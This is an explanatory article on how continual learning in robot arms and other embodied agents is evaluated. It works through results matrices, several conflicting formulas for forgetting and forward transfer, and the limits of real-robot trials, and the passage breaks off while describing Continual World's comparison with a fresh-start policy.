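# Evaluating Continual Learning in Embodied Agents: Metrics, Benchmarks and Fair Comparison

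## What does it mean to test whether a robot keeps learning?

Continual learning is learning from a changing stream of tasks or data without having all of it available at once. Many researchers call it "lifelong learning", and *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) treats the two terms as synonyms. An embodied agent is a robot or simulated agent that perceives an environment and acts in it, and its actions affect what it observes next. Evaluating continual learning in such an agent means finding out whether it can learn new skills without losing the ones it already has.

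In most machine learning, engineers collect all the data first, shuffle it and train on the whole, so the model doesn't have to keep learning afterwards. Lesort and colleagues list situations in which this is impossible: somebody has discarded the old data, the owner has lost the right to use it, or the onboard computer is too weak to retrain on everything. The obvious alternative is to train the existing model further on the new data alone, but this works poorly for neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and training on a new task changes weights that the old task depended on. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) describe an abrupt loss of earlier knowledge, usually called catastrophic forgetting.

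*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a simulated benchmark for robot arms, gives the example of a robot that learns to fetch juice from a fridge, moves on to other tasks, and then fails to fetch the juice. The robot may have forgotten the location of the juice or the movement that opens the door. A test that records only success or failure cannot distinguish between these causes.

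### One arm, three tasks

Suppose a robot arm on a table, with a camera above it, trains on three tasks in order: putting a bowl on a plate (task 1), opening a drawer (task 2) and pressing a button (task 3). Its policy, the program that turns camera images into movements, is a neural network. The period the arm spends training on one task is called a stage. After each stage, the experimenter stops the training and tests the policy on all three tasks, including any the arm has not yet practised.

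Each test consists of trials. A trial is one attempt at a task, usually scored as success or failure, and the success rate is the share of trials that succeed, so 16 successes in 20 trials give 0.80. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call this the dominant metric in the field, especially for experiments on physical robots. Suppose the arm produces these (fictitious) success rates:

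| | Task 1 (bowl) | Task 2 (drawer) | Task 3 (button) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After task 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

This is a results matrix, with one row per completed stage and one column per task. For comparison, an untrained policy scores 0.05 on every task.

Each column shows the success rate on one task over time. The rate for the bowl starts at 0.80, falls to 0.40 after the arm learns the drawer, and rises to 0.60 after it learns the button. The drop is forgetting, the loss of performance on a task after the agent learns later ones. The partial recovery could mean that practice with the button restored something useful for the bowl. It could also be luck, since the rise from 0.40 to 0.60 is a change from 8 to 12 successes in 20 trials.

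The diagonal, from 0.80 through 0.70 to 0.90, holds the score on each task right after the arm trained on it. The cells above the diagonal hold scores on tasks that the arm has not yet trained on. The 0.20 for the button after stage 1 is low, but it is four times the untrained policy's score, so training with the bowl seems to have taught the arm something about reaching for things. Researchers compute scores for forgetting and transfer from cells like these, sometimes with extra baselines. Lesort and colleagues put the stage first and the task second in their indices, but other papers do the reverse, so it is worth checking the order when reading a formula.

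The matrix reflects two properties, stability and plasticity. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines stability as the ability to maintain performance on old tasks while learning new ones, and plasticity as the ability to learn new tasks after training on earlier ones. Either is easy to achieve alone. Freezing the policy after stage 1 would make the arm perfectly stable, but it would never get better at opening the drawer than its initial 0.10. The survey adds a third requirement, scalability, which is the ability to learn many tasks with limited resources. Without this requirement, an agent with unlimited storage could avoid the problem by keeping all its data and training a separate model for every task.

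Results also depend on whether the arm receives task labels. A task label identifies the current task for the algorithm, such as a number from 1 to 3 or a written instruction like "open the drawer". An arm that receives labels has an easier job than one that must work out the task from the camera image, so their results are not directly comparable.

The scores in the matrix need baselines for comparison. A single-task baseline is the performance of a model trained on one task alone. Suppose it is 0.75 for the drawer and 0.85 for the button. The arm's 0.70 on the drawer is then slightly below what it could have reached by training only on that task, while its 0.90 on the button is slightly above. A multitask baseline is the performance of a model trained on data from all the tasks at once. It shows what the arm might have achieved if the tasks had not come one at a time.

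### How the arm learns, and how researchers try to stop it forgetting

A robot can learn a task in two main ways. In learning from demonstrations, a person steers the arm through the task many times, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the person's actions in the same situations. In learning from reward, usually called reinforcement learning, the arm tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on sets of ten Atari video games, and tested them on all ten at regular intervals. On a robot the reward is often sparse. For example, the arm may get a signal only when the bowl is on the plate, and an untrained arm almost never gets it there. Liu and colleagues chose demonstrations for that reason, and supply 50 for each task.

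Whichever way the arm learns, the simplest method for a sequence of tasks is sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. Experience replay stores some data from earlier tasks and mixes it into later training, so the arm keeps training on the bowl task while it learns the drawer task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no old data. It adds a penalty that pulls each weight back towards its old value, more strongly for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) goes further and freezes the important weights. After each task, it prunes a large share of the weights, retrains and freezes the rest, and makes the pruned ones available for the next task. At test time it uses only the weights that belong to the current task, so it must be told which task that is.

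All of these methods can start from an untrained network, but since about 2025 much of the work has started from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. Pretraining seems to help a good deal. In the simulated experiments of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two VLA models with experience replay forgot little or nothing, while smaller policies without pretraining forgot much more. Pretraining alone did not protect the two models, which forgot severely under sequential fine-tuning.

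In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on physical robot arms. They trained a VLA model with about 2.7 billion parameters on five one-armed tasks in sequence, using 500 demonstrations for each. Their replay method stored about 100 old demonstrations in total, shared among the earlier tasks, and used them in roughly one of every five training steps. Scores range from 0 to 100, and those for sequential fine-tuning and replay were measured after the whole sequence.

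| Task, in training order | Single-task baseline | Multitask baseline | Sequential fine-tuning | Experience replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 97.5 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang cup | 97.5 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Press button | 100 | 33.3 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold towel | 52 | 92 | 32 | 96 |
| Push box | 85 | 95 | 85 | 95 |

Liu and colleagues treat sequential fine-tuning as an approximate lower bound for continual learning methods and multitask training as an approximate upper bound. Sequential fine-tuning fit that expectation, since the model retained only the last task, but multitask training averaged 82.6, below replay's 97.2, with the same total number of training steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between skills that the model has to learn simultaneously. However, nine tenths of the gap in this table comes from the button task, and they list only one random seed, so a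 single unlucky training run could account for most of it. Their second sequence, five tasks for two arms, is better evidence because multitask training scored below replay on every task. The single-task baseline also needs caution. A model trained only on the towel task scored 52, so beating that baseline by a wide margin may only show that the baseline was weak.

### Why a robot is harder to test than an image classifier

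Much of the vocabulary above comes from research on image classification, where testing is easy. A classifier looks at a fixed set of pictures, and a mistake on one does not affect the next. A robot's actions change what it sees next. If the arm reaches two centimetres too far to the left, it nudges the bowl, creating a scene that may appear in none of its demonstrations. When the robot learns from reward, its policy also determines what data it trains on. As Pan and colleagues note, the data then shift whenever the policy does, even if the task stays the same.

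A robot's outcomes also vary between trials, unlike those of a fixed classifier, which normally gives the same answer to the same picture. An arm can succeed at a grasp and fail at what looks like the same grasp a minute later because the bowl sat at a slightly different angle. Only repeated trials can average out this variation, and they are scarce on real hardware. Researchers typically compare manipulation policies on just 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).

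Trials on real robots are scarce because someone has to reset the scene between attempts. In the real-robot benchmarks that *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) reviews, a person usually still does this, and rigorous protocols still rely on people to judge the outcome. Some systems now reset the scene by themselves, but *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which describes a set of low-cost arms built for testing in parallel, still lists the reset as the main manual step. Manual resets can narrow the test as well as slow it down. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports between 8 and 24 real trials per task, with starting positions that generally varied less than in simulation because an operator had to be able to set them up reliably.

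Evaluating continual learning takes many more trials than a single-task study, which tests one policy on one task. The three-task matrix has nine cells, so running 20 trials per cell takes 180 trials, each with a reset. Ten tasks require 2,000 trials, or 100 hours of work at three minutes per trial, for one method and one training run. Liu and colleagues cut the number of trials nearly in half by testing the agent only on tasks it has already learned, which leaves the cells above the diagonal empty. They also use a simulator, where resets take no manual work.

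When there are so few trials, partial credit can provide more information from each one. Zhu and colleagues award it because they argue that pass or fail is too coarse for long tasks. Stacking the bowls has four steps: approach the bowl, lift it, carry it over the other bowl, and release it so that it stays. Scoring each step distinguishes an arm that has forgotten only the release from one that no longer finds the bowl, which is useful when studying forgetting. However, the score can't be read as a success rate, because an arm that always completes the first three steps but never the fourth would score 75 without ever stacking a bowl.

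The robot's hardware also limits which methods are practical. Lesort and colleagues describe robots as fragile, expensive to repair and dependent on recharging, with little memory and computing power on board. A method that needs a data centre between tasks may do very well in a results matrix and still be useless on the robot.

### What a final score leaves out

A second arm could end with the same bottom row as the first (0.60, 0.50, 0.90) without having forgotten anything. Its bowl score was 0.60 from the start and never changed, and its drawer score was already 0.50 straight after training, so it had just learned the first two tasks less well than the first arm. A report that gave only the final average, 0.67, would make the two arms look equal, although the first needs better protection for its old skills and the second needs to learn better in the first place.

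In 2019, when most work on continual learning still used static datasets or simulation, Lesort and colleagues wrote that it is "not enough to observe good final accuracy" to know whether a method will carry over to robots. They argued that one should also measure how fast the method learns and forgets, whether it transfers knowledge between tasks, and whether it is stable and efficient while it learns. They considered even a complete matrix insufficient, because two laboratories can obtain identical matrices under very different conditions. They therefore drew up thirteen questions, in five groups, that anyone proposing a method should answer.

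The first group of questions, about data, covers whether the arm kept old demonstrations and whether the experimenters used the final results to go back and tune the method. A robot at work can't go back and relearn its tasks with a better-tuned method. The second group, about prior knowledge, covers whether the method started from a pretrained model and whether it knew in advance how many tasks would come. The questions about resources cover how much memory and computation the method needs and whether these grow with each task. The questions about supervision cover whether the arm received task labels in training and in testing, and how much of the data had labels of any kind.

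The last group, on expected performance, has only one question: what should the agent still remember at the end, and is some forgetting acceptable? Papers seldom discuss it. The drop from 0.80 to 0.60 on the bowl task doesn't matter if the arm's owner has thrown away the plates, but 0.90 on the button task may be far too low if the button is an emergency stop.

Researchers using the framework disclose their answers to its thirteen questions so that readers can see whether two methods were tested on the same problem. The framework doesn't prescribe right answers. Its questions reflect a field that did most of its testing on images, and none of them covers how many trials a success rate is based on or who resets the scene between trials.

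## How is forgetting measured?

The simplest summary of a results matrix is the average of its bottom row, which gives the success rate over all tasks once training has finished. For the arm that learned the bowl, the drawer and the button in turn, this final average is (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.667. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, also report an average over the course of training. After each stage they average the success rate over the tasks met so far, and then they average those values. The arm scores 0.80 after stage 1, 0.55 after stage 2 and 0.667 after stage 3, so its average over training is 0.672. This second measure suits a robot that has to work while it is still learning.

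Many papers label their success column "SR", for success rate, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses SR for the final average. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, SR is almost certainly the success rate right after the model learned each task. There π0, a VLA model with about three billion parameters, has an SR of 0.910 after sequential fine-tuning on ten object-handling tasks, but its forgetting score of 0.696 means that it lost most of its old skills. Those two numbers are consistent only if SR is measured right after each task. By that convention the arm would score 0.80 instead of 0.667.

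### One matrix, five amounts of forgetting

Researchers measure forgetting by comparing a task's score right after training with its score later. R(i, j) is the success rate on task j after stage i, K is the number of tasks, and D(i, j) = R(j, j) − R(i, j) is the drop. The arm's matrix gives three drops: 0.40 for the bowl after stage 2, 0.20 for the bowl after stage 3, and 0.20 for the drawer after stage 3. The button has no drop because no stage follows it.

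Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer as the average change in performance on earlier tasks from when each was learned to the end of the sequence, so negative values mean forgetting. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, averaged the changes measured after every later task, not just the last. The LIBERO benchmark's negative backward transfer (NBT) reverses the sign, so positive values mean forgetting. It averages the change for each task over all later stages, then averages the results across tasks.

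The last task has no later stages, and papers differ in how they treat it when averaging forgetting. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out, while *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) includes it with a value of zero. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, measures the drops at the end of the sequence and also divides by the total number of tasks. Yan and colleagues and He and colleagues compare the final score with the best earlier score instead of the score right after training.

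| Measure | Definition | On the arm's matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) | Minus the mean of D(K, j) over the first K − 1 tasks | −(0.20 + 0.20) / 2 | −0.20 |
| Backward transfer (Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues) | Minus the mean of D(i, j) over all pairs with i > j | −(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 | −0.267 |
| NBT without the last task | Mean of D(i, j) over later stages for each task, then over the first K − 1 tasks | (0.30 + 0.20) / 2 | 0.25 |
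| NBT with the last task at zero | The same, but over all K tasks | (0.30 + 0.20 + 0) / 3 | 0.167 |
| Forgetting (Continual World) | Mean of D(K, j) over all K tasks | (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3 | 0.133 |
| Forgetting from the best earlier score | Highest R(i, j) from stage j to stage K − 1, minus R(K, j), averaged over the first K − 1 tasks | (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 | 0.20 |

Ignoring sign, the same arm has five different forgetting scores, and the largest is twice the smallest. They differ partly because some averages include the last task and others don't. Here the last task is the button, and no training follows it, so its forgetting is always zero. Including it lowers the average by a third when there are three tasks and by a tenth when there are ten.

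The rest comes from weighting. With ten tasks there are 45 drops, nine for task 1 and one for task 9. The average used by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues counts all 45 equally, so the early tasks dominate it. NBT gives every task the same weight, so the one later test of task 9 counts as much as all nine later tests of task 1 combined.

These differences cause confusion because, as of 2026, "NBT" can refer to at least two of the formulas. Kim and colleagues' method has an NBT of 0.065 on sequences of three simulated assembly tasks, but the same policy would score 0.043 under Ruiz and colleagues' convention.

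The NBT formula printed in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* covers all K tasks, but for the last task it divides zero by zero. The results suggest that the calculation skipped that task. One small policy has an NBT of 0.779 and an SR of 0.753. If SR is the average score right after training, NBT could not be higher than SR with the last task counted as a drop of zero.

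The forgetting formula in He and colleagues' paper divides by the nine earlier tasks, but the averages in the results table are correct only if the divisor is ten. For experience replay, the nine drops add up to 196 percentage points, which is 21.8 per task, but the table gives 19.6.

The safest way to compare two papers is to recompute both scores from the full matrices, if they are available. The order of the indices still matters, because Kim and colleagues write the stage first, while the task comes first in the VLA study. A reader who assumed the stage came first in the VLA study's formula would use scores from above the diagonal and get an NBT of 0.525 for the arm instead of 0.25.

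### Drops that recover, and losses that cancel

Suppose the bowl had recovered completely, from 0.40 back to 0.80. Every measure that takes its later score only from the bottom row would then show no loss on the bowl, even though the arm placed only half as many bowls as before for a whole stage. NBT would still record a loss of 0.20. NBT is more useful for a household robot that works between lessons, because the dip affects its owner. A factory that installs the policy only after the last stage can ignore the dip and use the final score.

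Kim and colleagues report both NBT and end-of-sequence forgetting, which are more informative together than either is alone. In one of their sequences, the policy learns to thread a nut, then insert a peg, then mesh a gear. On this sequence, their experience-replay baseline has an NBT of 0.339 and an end-of-sequence forgetting of 0.529.

With three tasks, the two scores differ only in how they treat task 1, and the gap between them is a quarter of the drop in task 1 success during stage 3. Success at threading the nut (task 1) must therefore have fallen by about 0.76 while the policy learned to mesh the gear. It was at least that high before stage 3, so learning the peg task had reduced it comparatively little.

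Averaging over tasks also loses information. Backward transfer and NBT both average signed changes, so a gain on one task offsets a loss on another. Ruiz and colleagues trained π0 with experience replay on ten tasks from LIBERO-Spatial and obtained an NBT of only 0.026, which they attribute to a single task. If the changes on the other nine roughly cancelled out, that task lost about 26 percentage points on average over the later stages.

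The choice of reference score matters most when tasks overlap. In one set of robot experiments by Yan and colleagues, some demonstrations of a task appear outside its own stage, so the policy can reach its best score on the task well after that stage ends. If the arm's bowl score had risen to 0.90 after stage 2 and then ended at 0.60, the drop from the diagonal would be 0.20 and the drop from the best earlier score would be 0.30. The larger figure is fairer here, although chance tends to inflate the best of several noisy scores.

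A results matrix also has no columns for skills that the policy had before the sequence began. This mattered little when policies started untrained, but a pretrained policy starts with many skills that it can lose. *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both "forgetting", the drop in performance since the stage in which the policy learned a task, and "retention", the change relative to the original policy.

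DSRL, one of the methods tested, keeps the policy frozen and trains a small network to choose the random noise that the policy turns into actions. After training on eight new LIBERO tasks in sequence, it had forgotten 78.3 points on those tasks. It had also lost 30.8 points on the four groups of tasks that the original policy could already do, which a matrix covering only the eight new tasks would not include.

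### Drops within a stage

All the measures so far use at most one score per task and stage. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2023), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when training on a new task began and then recovered, even with experience replay. They called this temporary drop the stability gap. Tests at the end of each stage miss it, so De Lange et al. proposed also reporting the lowest accuracy that each old task reaches.

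It is hard to tell from the robot studies discussed here whether robot policies behave the same way, because their forgetting scores use only one test of each old task per stage. Kim and colleagues come closest to the finer schedule, testing the policy in simulation every 50,000 steps in stages of 500,000 steps. But their forgetting formulas use only one checkpoint from each stage, the earliest one at which the new task reached its best score. Performance on an old task could collapse and recover before that checkpoint without affecting the forgetting score.

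Frequent testing is difficult on real hardware because it requires so many trials. Testing the three-task arm at ten points in every stage, with 20 trials per task each time, would take 1,800 trials instead of 180. The extra testing is worthwhile only if the robot works while it trains. If engineers train a copy of the policy elsewhere and install it after the stage ends, the robot never runs the weakened policy.

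### Low forgetting can mean that little was learned

A policy that succeeds in 10% of its trials can't later lose more than 10 percentage points. For example, in results from He and colleagues, experience replay and LwF-LoRA, a method that penalises the model for changing its old outputs, both lost 10 percentage points on the third of ten tasks. Replay's success rate fell from 86% to 76%, while LwF-LoRA's fell from 10% to zero.

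The same thing happens in the averages. In He and colleagues' comparison, forgetting was similar for replay (19.6 points) and another method, Info-VLA (21.2 points), but replay ended at 70.2% success and Info-VLA at 28.6%. Adding the losses back to these final rates gives a best average of about 90% for replay and 50% for Info-VLA. Replay therefore lost just over a fifth of its best average, while Info-VLA lost over two fifths.

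Ranking methods by forgetting can put a policy that got worse overall in first place. In Kim and colleagues' three-task assembly sequences, a method called Simple Recipe, which fine-tunes the VLA model directly with reinforcement learning, has the lowest NBT at 0.038. Its final average success is 0.594, below the 0.687 of the base policy without reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues' own method has a higher NBT, 0.065, but a final average success of 0.917. The training budget may have been too small for Simple Recipe, so the result doesn't show that the method is bad, only that its low NBT here doesn't reflect good overall performance.

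Tharwat and colleagues found a similar case on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark. DSRL forgot only 1.6 points, which they attribute to it never improving much on the original policy. It ended at 63.6%, against 63.7% for the original. A variant designed to also preserve earlier behaviour forgot 12.9 points but ended no worse, at 65.1%.

Some methods have zero forgetting by construction. If each task has its own module, frozen after training, later stages can't change it, and each column of the matrix stays constant below the diagonal. Tharwat and colleagues include such a set of modules as a reference. It reaches 81.8% on CALVIN and 91.3% on LIBERO, but it needs to be told which task it faces and stores one more module per task. PackNet's frozen weights protect old tasks in the same way. Because the design of these methods guarantees zero forgetting, the informative results are the final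 success rate and what the method requires, such as task labels and extra storage. A frozen module can also serve as a control, because any change in its score on retesting must be noise.

### Dividing by what the policy had learned

One remedy is to divide each drop by the score it started from. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* does this in an appendix with a normalised NBT, which divides every drop D(i, j) by R(j, j), averages over the later stages as before, and excludes tasks on which the policy never succeeded. Falls from 0.90 to zero and from 0.40 to zero then both count as 1.0, whereas ordinary NBT gives 0.90 and 0.40. For the arm, the normalised values are 0.375 for the bowl task and 0.286 for the drawer task, which average 0.33.

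The paper's results on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long and varied tasks, allow a test with a strong and a weak policy. The strong policy is GR00T N1.5, a pretrained VLA model with about three billion parameters. The weak one is BC-Transformer, which has about 15 million parameters, most of them trained from scratch. Both used experience replay with 10, 100 or 1,000 stored samples per task. The "share lost" below is NBT divided by average success. It only approximates the normalised score, which does the division separately for each task.

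| Stored samples per task | GR00T: success | GR00T: NBT | GR00T: share lost | BC-Transformer: success | BC-Transformer: NBT | BC-Transformer: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.766 | 0.90 | 0.367 | 0.339 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.854 | 0.525 | 0.61 | 0.403 | 0.382 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.820 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 0.376 | 0.192 | 0.51 |

By NBT, GR00T appears to forget more than twice as much as BC-Transformer with 10 samples, but both lost about nine tenths of the success they had. With 100 samples, GR00T still looks worse by NBT, although it kept over a third of its success and BC-Transformer kept only about a twentieth. Normalising by the success each policy had before forgetting clearly helps in this comparison.

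Normalisation doesn't fully solve the problem, because the formula uses zero as the floor even when a policy has some success before training. Suppose an untrained policy scores 0.05, a weak policy falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and a strong one falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The weak and strong policies both get a normalised score of 0.50, but the weak one has lost everything it gained from training, while the strong one still succeeds nine times as often as an untrained policy.

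The error can be large for pretrained policies. If a policy on CALVIN reached 81.8%, the score of the separate modules, and then fell back to the original 63.7%, it would have lost its entire gain, but the normalised score would be only 0.22. Subtracting the starting score from the denominator would fix this, but it would make the values very unstable for tasks on which the policy had gained little.

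The ratio is unstable when success rates are low. A policy with a success rate of 0.10 has succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, so one fewer success on the next test counts as 50% forgetting. Excluding the tasks with zero success also makes a policy that failed to learn half of the sequence look better than it is, because the score then covers only the other half. And a policy that stays at 0.10 throughout gets a forgetting score of zero, as it does with ordinary NBT. A forgetting score, normalised or not, should therefore be reported with a success rate.

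### Lost performance and lost knowledge

A policy with a success rate of zero on an old task may still retain some knowledge of it and fail only because one of its parts no longer fits the others. The VLA study looked for such knowledge by swapping parts between two versions of π0, saved after tasks k and k + 1. It combined the backbone of one version, which processes images and instructions, with the action head of the other, which produces the movements.

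Both combinations of older and newer backbone and action head did worse on task k than the version saved right after learning it, but better than the version saved one task later. In all four groups of LIBERO tasks, using the newer backbone reduced performance more than using the newer action head. This suggests that more of the loss came from changes in how the model processed the scene and the instruction than from changes in how it moved. The evidence is indirect, since two parts that weren't trained together may work badly as a pair even if neither has forgotten anything.

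Relearning speed is a more direct measure. The experimenter trains the policy on the old task again, counts the steps until it regains its earlier peak, and divides that count by the number of steps in the original training. If the arm first trained on the bowl for 10,000 steps and later needed 700 to get back to 0.80, the ratio would be 0.07. A ratio near or above 1 suggests that the policy had to relearn the task almost from scratch. Psychologists have measured human memory in much the same way since Hermann Ebbinghaus in the 1880s.

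In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, π0 had a ratio between 0.062 and 0.067 on three groups of LIBERO tasks and 0.105 on LIBERO-10, slightly above the "fewer than 10%" that the text gives for all four. Its original training took 10,000 steps per task, so these ratios correspond to roughly 600 to 1,050 steps. BC-Transformer needed between 1.36 and 1.87 times its original training on three of the groups but only a third on LIBERO-Goal, so the small policy had also retained some of what it learned there.

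Some of the saving may come from extra training rather than memory. When π0 first learned task k, it had trained only on the tasks before it, but when it relearned task k, its backbone had also trained on task k + 1. Every task in LIBERO-Spatial consists of putting a black bowl on a plate, so training on one helps a good deal with learning another. A cleaner test would include a policy that had trained on task k + 1 but never on task k. One additional task probably can't account for a fifteenfold saving, but without that control we can't tell how much it contributed.

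A low ratio means that a lost skill can be repaired quickly, but the robot still can't do the task until someone repairs it. The repair in this experiment also used the complete set of demonstrations for the old task. Anyone who had kept those could have replayed some of them during the later stages, which might have prevented the loss entirely.

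## How is the benefit of earlier learning for new tasks measured?

A robot arm that has learned to put a bowl on a plate has practiced reaching and gripping, which may help it learn to open a drawer. Most papers call this benefit forward transfer (FWT), but the name covers several formulas. Some measure success on the new task before any practice, some measure success after practice, and others measure how fast the agent learns during practice.

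### Before practice and after practice

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) take the success rate on each task just before its own stage and subtract the score of an untrained network. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) average all the cells above the diagonal of the results matrix and subtract nothing. Zhu and colleagues take the success rate right after training on each task and subtract the single-task baseline. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, also use success right after training, but without a baseline. The three-task arm gets four different scores:

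| Forward transfer according to | On the arm's matrix | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | ((0.10 − 0.05) + (0.30 − 0.05)) / 2 | 0.15 | Does earlier training help with a task before any practice on it? |
| Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 | 0.20 | How often does the policy succeed on tasks it has not reached yet? |
| Zhu and colleagues | ((0.70 − 0.75) + (0.90 − 0.85)) / 2 | 0.00 | After practice, is the policy better than one trained on that task alone? |
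| Du and colleagues | (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 | 0.80 | How well does the policy do on each task right after training on it? |

The 0.15 and the 0.00 are compatible because earlier training gave the arm a head start on the drawer and the button, but on average that advantage had disappeared by the end of each stage.

The 0.80 average measures plasticity rather than transfer. An arm whose memory was erased before every stage would score 0.80 on the bowl and match the single-task baselines of 0.75 and 0.85 on the other two tasks, so its average would also be 0.80.

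Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues left out the untrained score to keep their measure from going negative. Without it, a positive score can reflect only guessing. In their image classification experiment, all five strategies, from plain sequential training to retraining on all the data so far, scored exactly 0.1000, which is also what guessing among each task's ten classes would give. Their average also counts later tasks more often. In the arm example, the button task fills two of the three cells above the diagonal, and in a ten-task sequence the last task would fill nine of 45.

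Both measures of success before practice depend on the information the policy receives about the new task. If a robot arm receives only the number 3, nothing in that input indicates that it should press a button. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore expect little transfer of this kind when tasks are labeled with numbers, and more when they are described in words. Both measures also require the cells above the diagonal, which LIBERO's procedure leaves empty.

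A single-task baseline isolates the effect of earlier training better, but the result is only as reliable as the baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' sequence of one-armed tasks on real robots, sequential fine-tuning had an average forward transfer of +11.6 points over four tasks, or about 46 points in total. The box task added nothing because its score of 85 matched its baseline, the button task couldn't add anything because its baseline was already 100, and the cup task could add at most 2.5. About 44 points must therefore come from the towel task, whose baseline of 52 may have been too weak.

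Experience replay's forward transfer, +11.4, was almost the same as sequential fine-tuning's. Sequential fine-tuning later lost an average of 81 points on its first four tasks, while replay lost nothing on average, but forward transfer doesn't reflect this difference because it is measured only up to the end of each task's own stage.

### The speed of learning

If the baseline already scores 100, a policy with useful experience can't achieve a better final score, but it might reach 100 in half the time. To find out, the experimenter has to test the policy during the stage and plot a learning curve, which shows the success rate as training proceeds.

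Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, turned this curve into a score for image classifiers, the learning curve area (LCA). They test the classifier on each new task before training and again after each of the first β small batches of data. If Z_b is the accuracy after b batches, averaged over all tasks, then

LCA_β = (Z_0 + Z_1 + … + Z_β) / (β + 1).

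If two models reach the same final accuracy, the one that learns faster has the larger area under its learning curve. Chaudhry and colleagues recommend a small β because they are interested in learning from few examples.

With β = 0, LCA uses only the test before training, and they describe it as the same as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer. The two measures are close, but LCA_0 includes the first task and doesn't subtract the untrained policy's score. For the arm, LCA_0 is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.15, which matches the earlier result by coincidence. If the untrained policy had scored zero and everything else had stayed the same, LCA_0 would be 0.13 and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure would be 0.20.

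LIBERO's FWT averages success over the whole stage. Liu and colleagues test the policy on the current task at 11 checkpoints over 50 epochs (passes through the demonstrations), average the 11 success rates, and then average over all tasks. They keep the best checkpoint and treat the policy as if it had stopped learning there. If the arm's success rate averages 0.50 during the bowl stage, 0.45 during the drawer stage and 0.70 during the button stage, its FWT is 0.55. Du and colleagues credit their FWT to LIBERO but use only the score at the end of each stage, so they would report 0.80 for the same arm.

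LIBERO's formula has no baseline, so an easy set of tasks produces a high FWT even if nothing transfers. Kim and colleagues, who use the formula for reinforcement learning, therefore also report the FWT of a policy whose learned components start afresh on every task, and they count only gains over that policy as transfer. On their three-task assembly sequences, the fresh-start policy scored 0.741 and elastic weight consolidation scored 0.593. Elastic weight consolidation thus learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh start would have, even though its FWT was positive.

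The unit on the horizontal axis also matters. If experience replay spends one training step in five on old demonstrations, then after 10,000 steps the policy has trained on the new task for only 8,000. Plotted against total training steps, its curve will probably rise more slowly than that of sequential fine-tuning, even if both methods learn equally well from each new demonstration. Whether this penalty is fair depends on whether computing time or demonstrations are scarcer.

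Robot time is often scarce on real hardware, and Kim and colleagues measure it directly. They let the robot practise until it has succeeded in 19 of its last 20 attempts, and compare the time this takes with the time a fresh learner needs. Earlier learning shortened the time by between 31.0% and 68.5%. The practice attempts also serve as the test, so the measure needs no extra trials, and minutes of robot time are easier to interpret than areas. However, the result depends on the threshold, which a policy can reach early by luck. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of at least 19 successes in any given 20 attempts, and a long stage contains many such windows. The measure also excludes the time spent collecting demonstrations.

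### Continual World's comparison with a fresh start

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues (2021) include the baseline in the formula. For each task, they train a second policy from scratch for the same million steps and compare the two learning curves. They define AUC as the area under the continual learner's curve divided by the length of the stage, which is the curve's average height. AUC_b is the same quantity for the policy trained from scratch.

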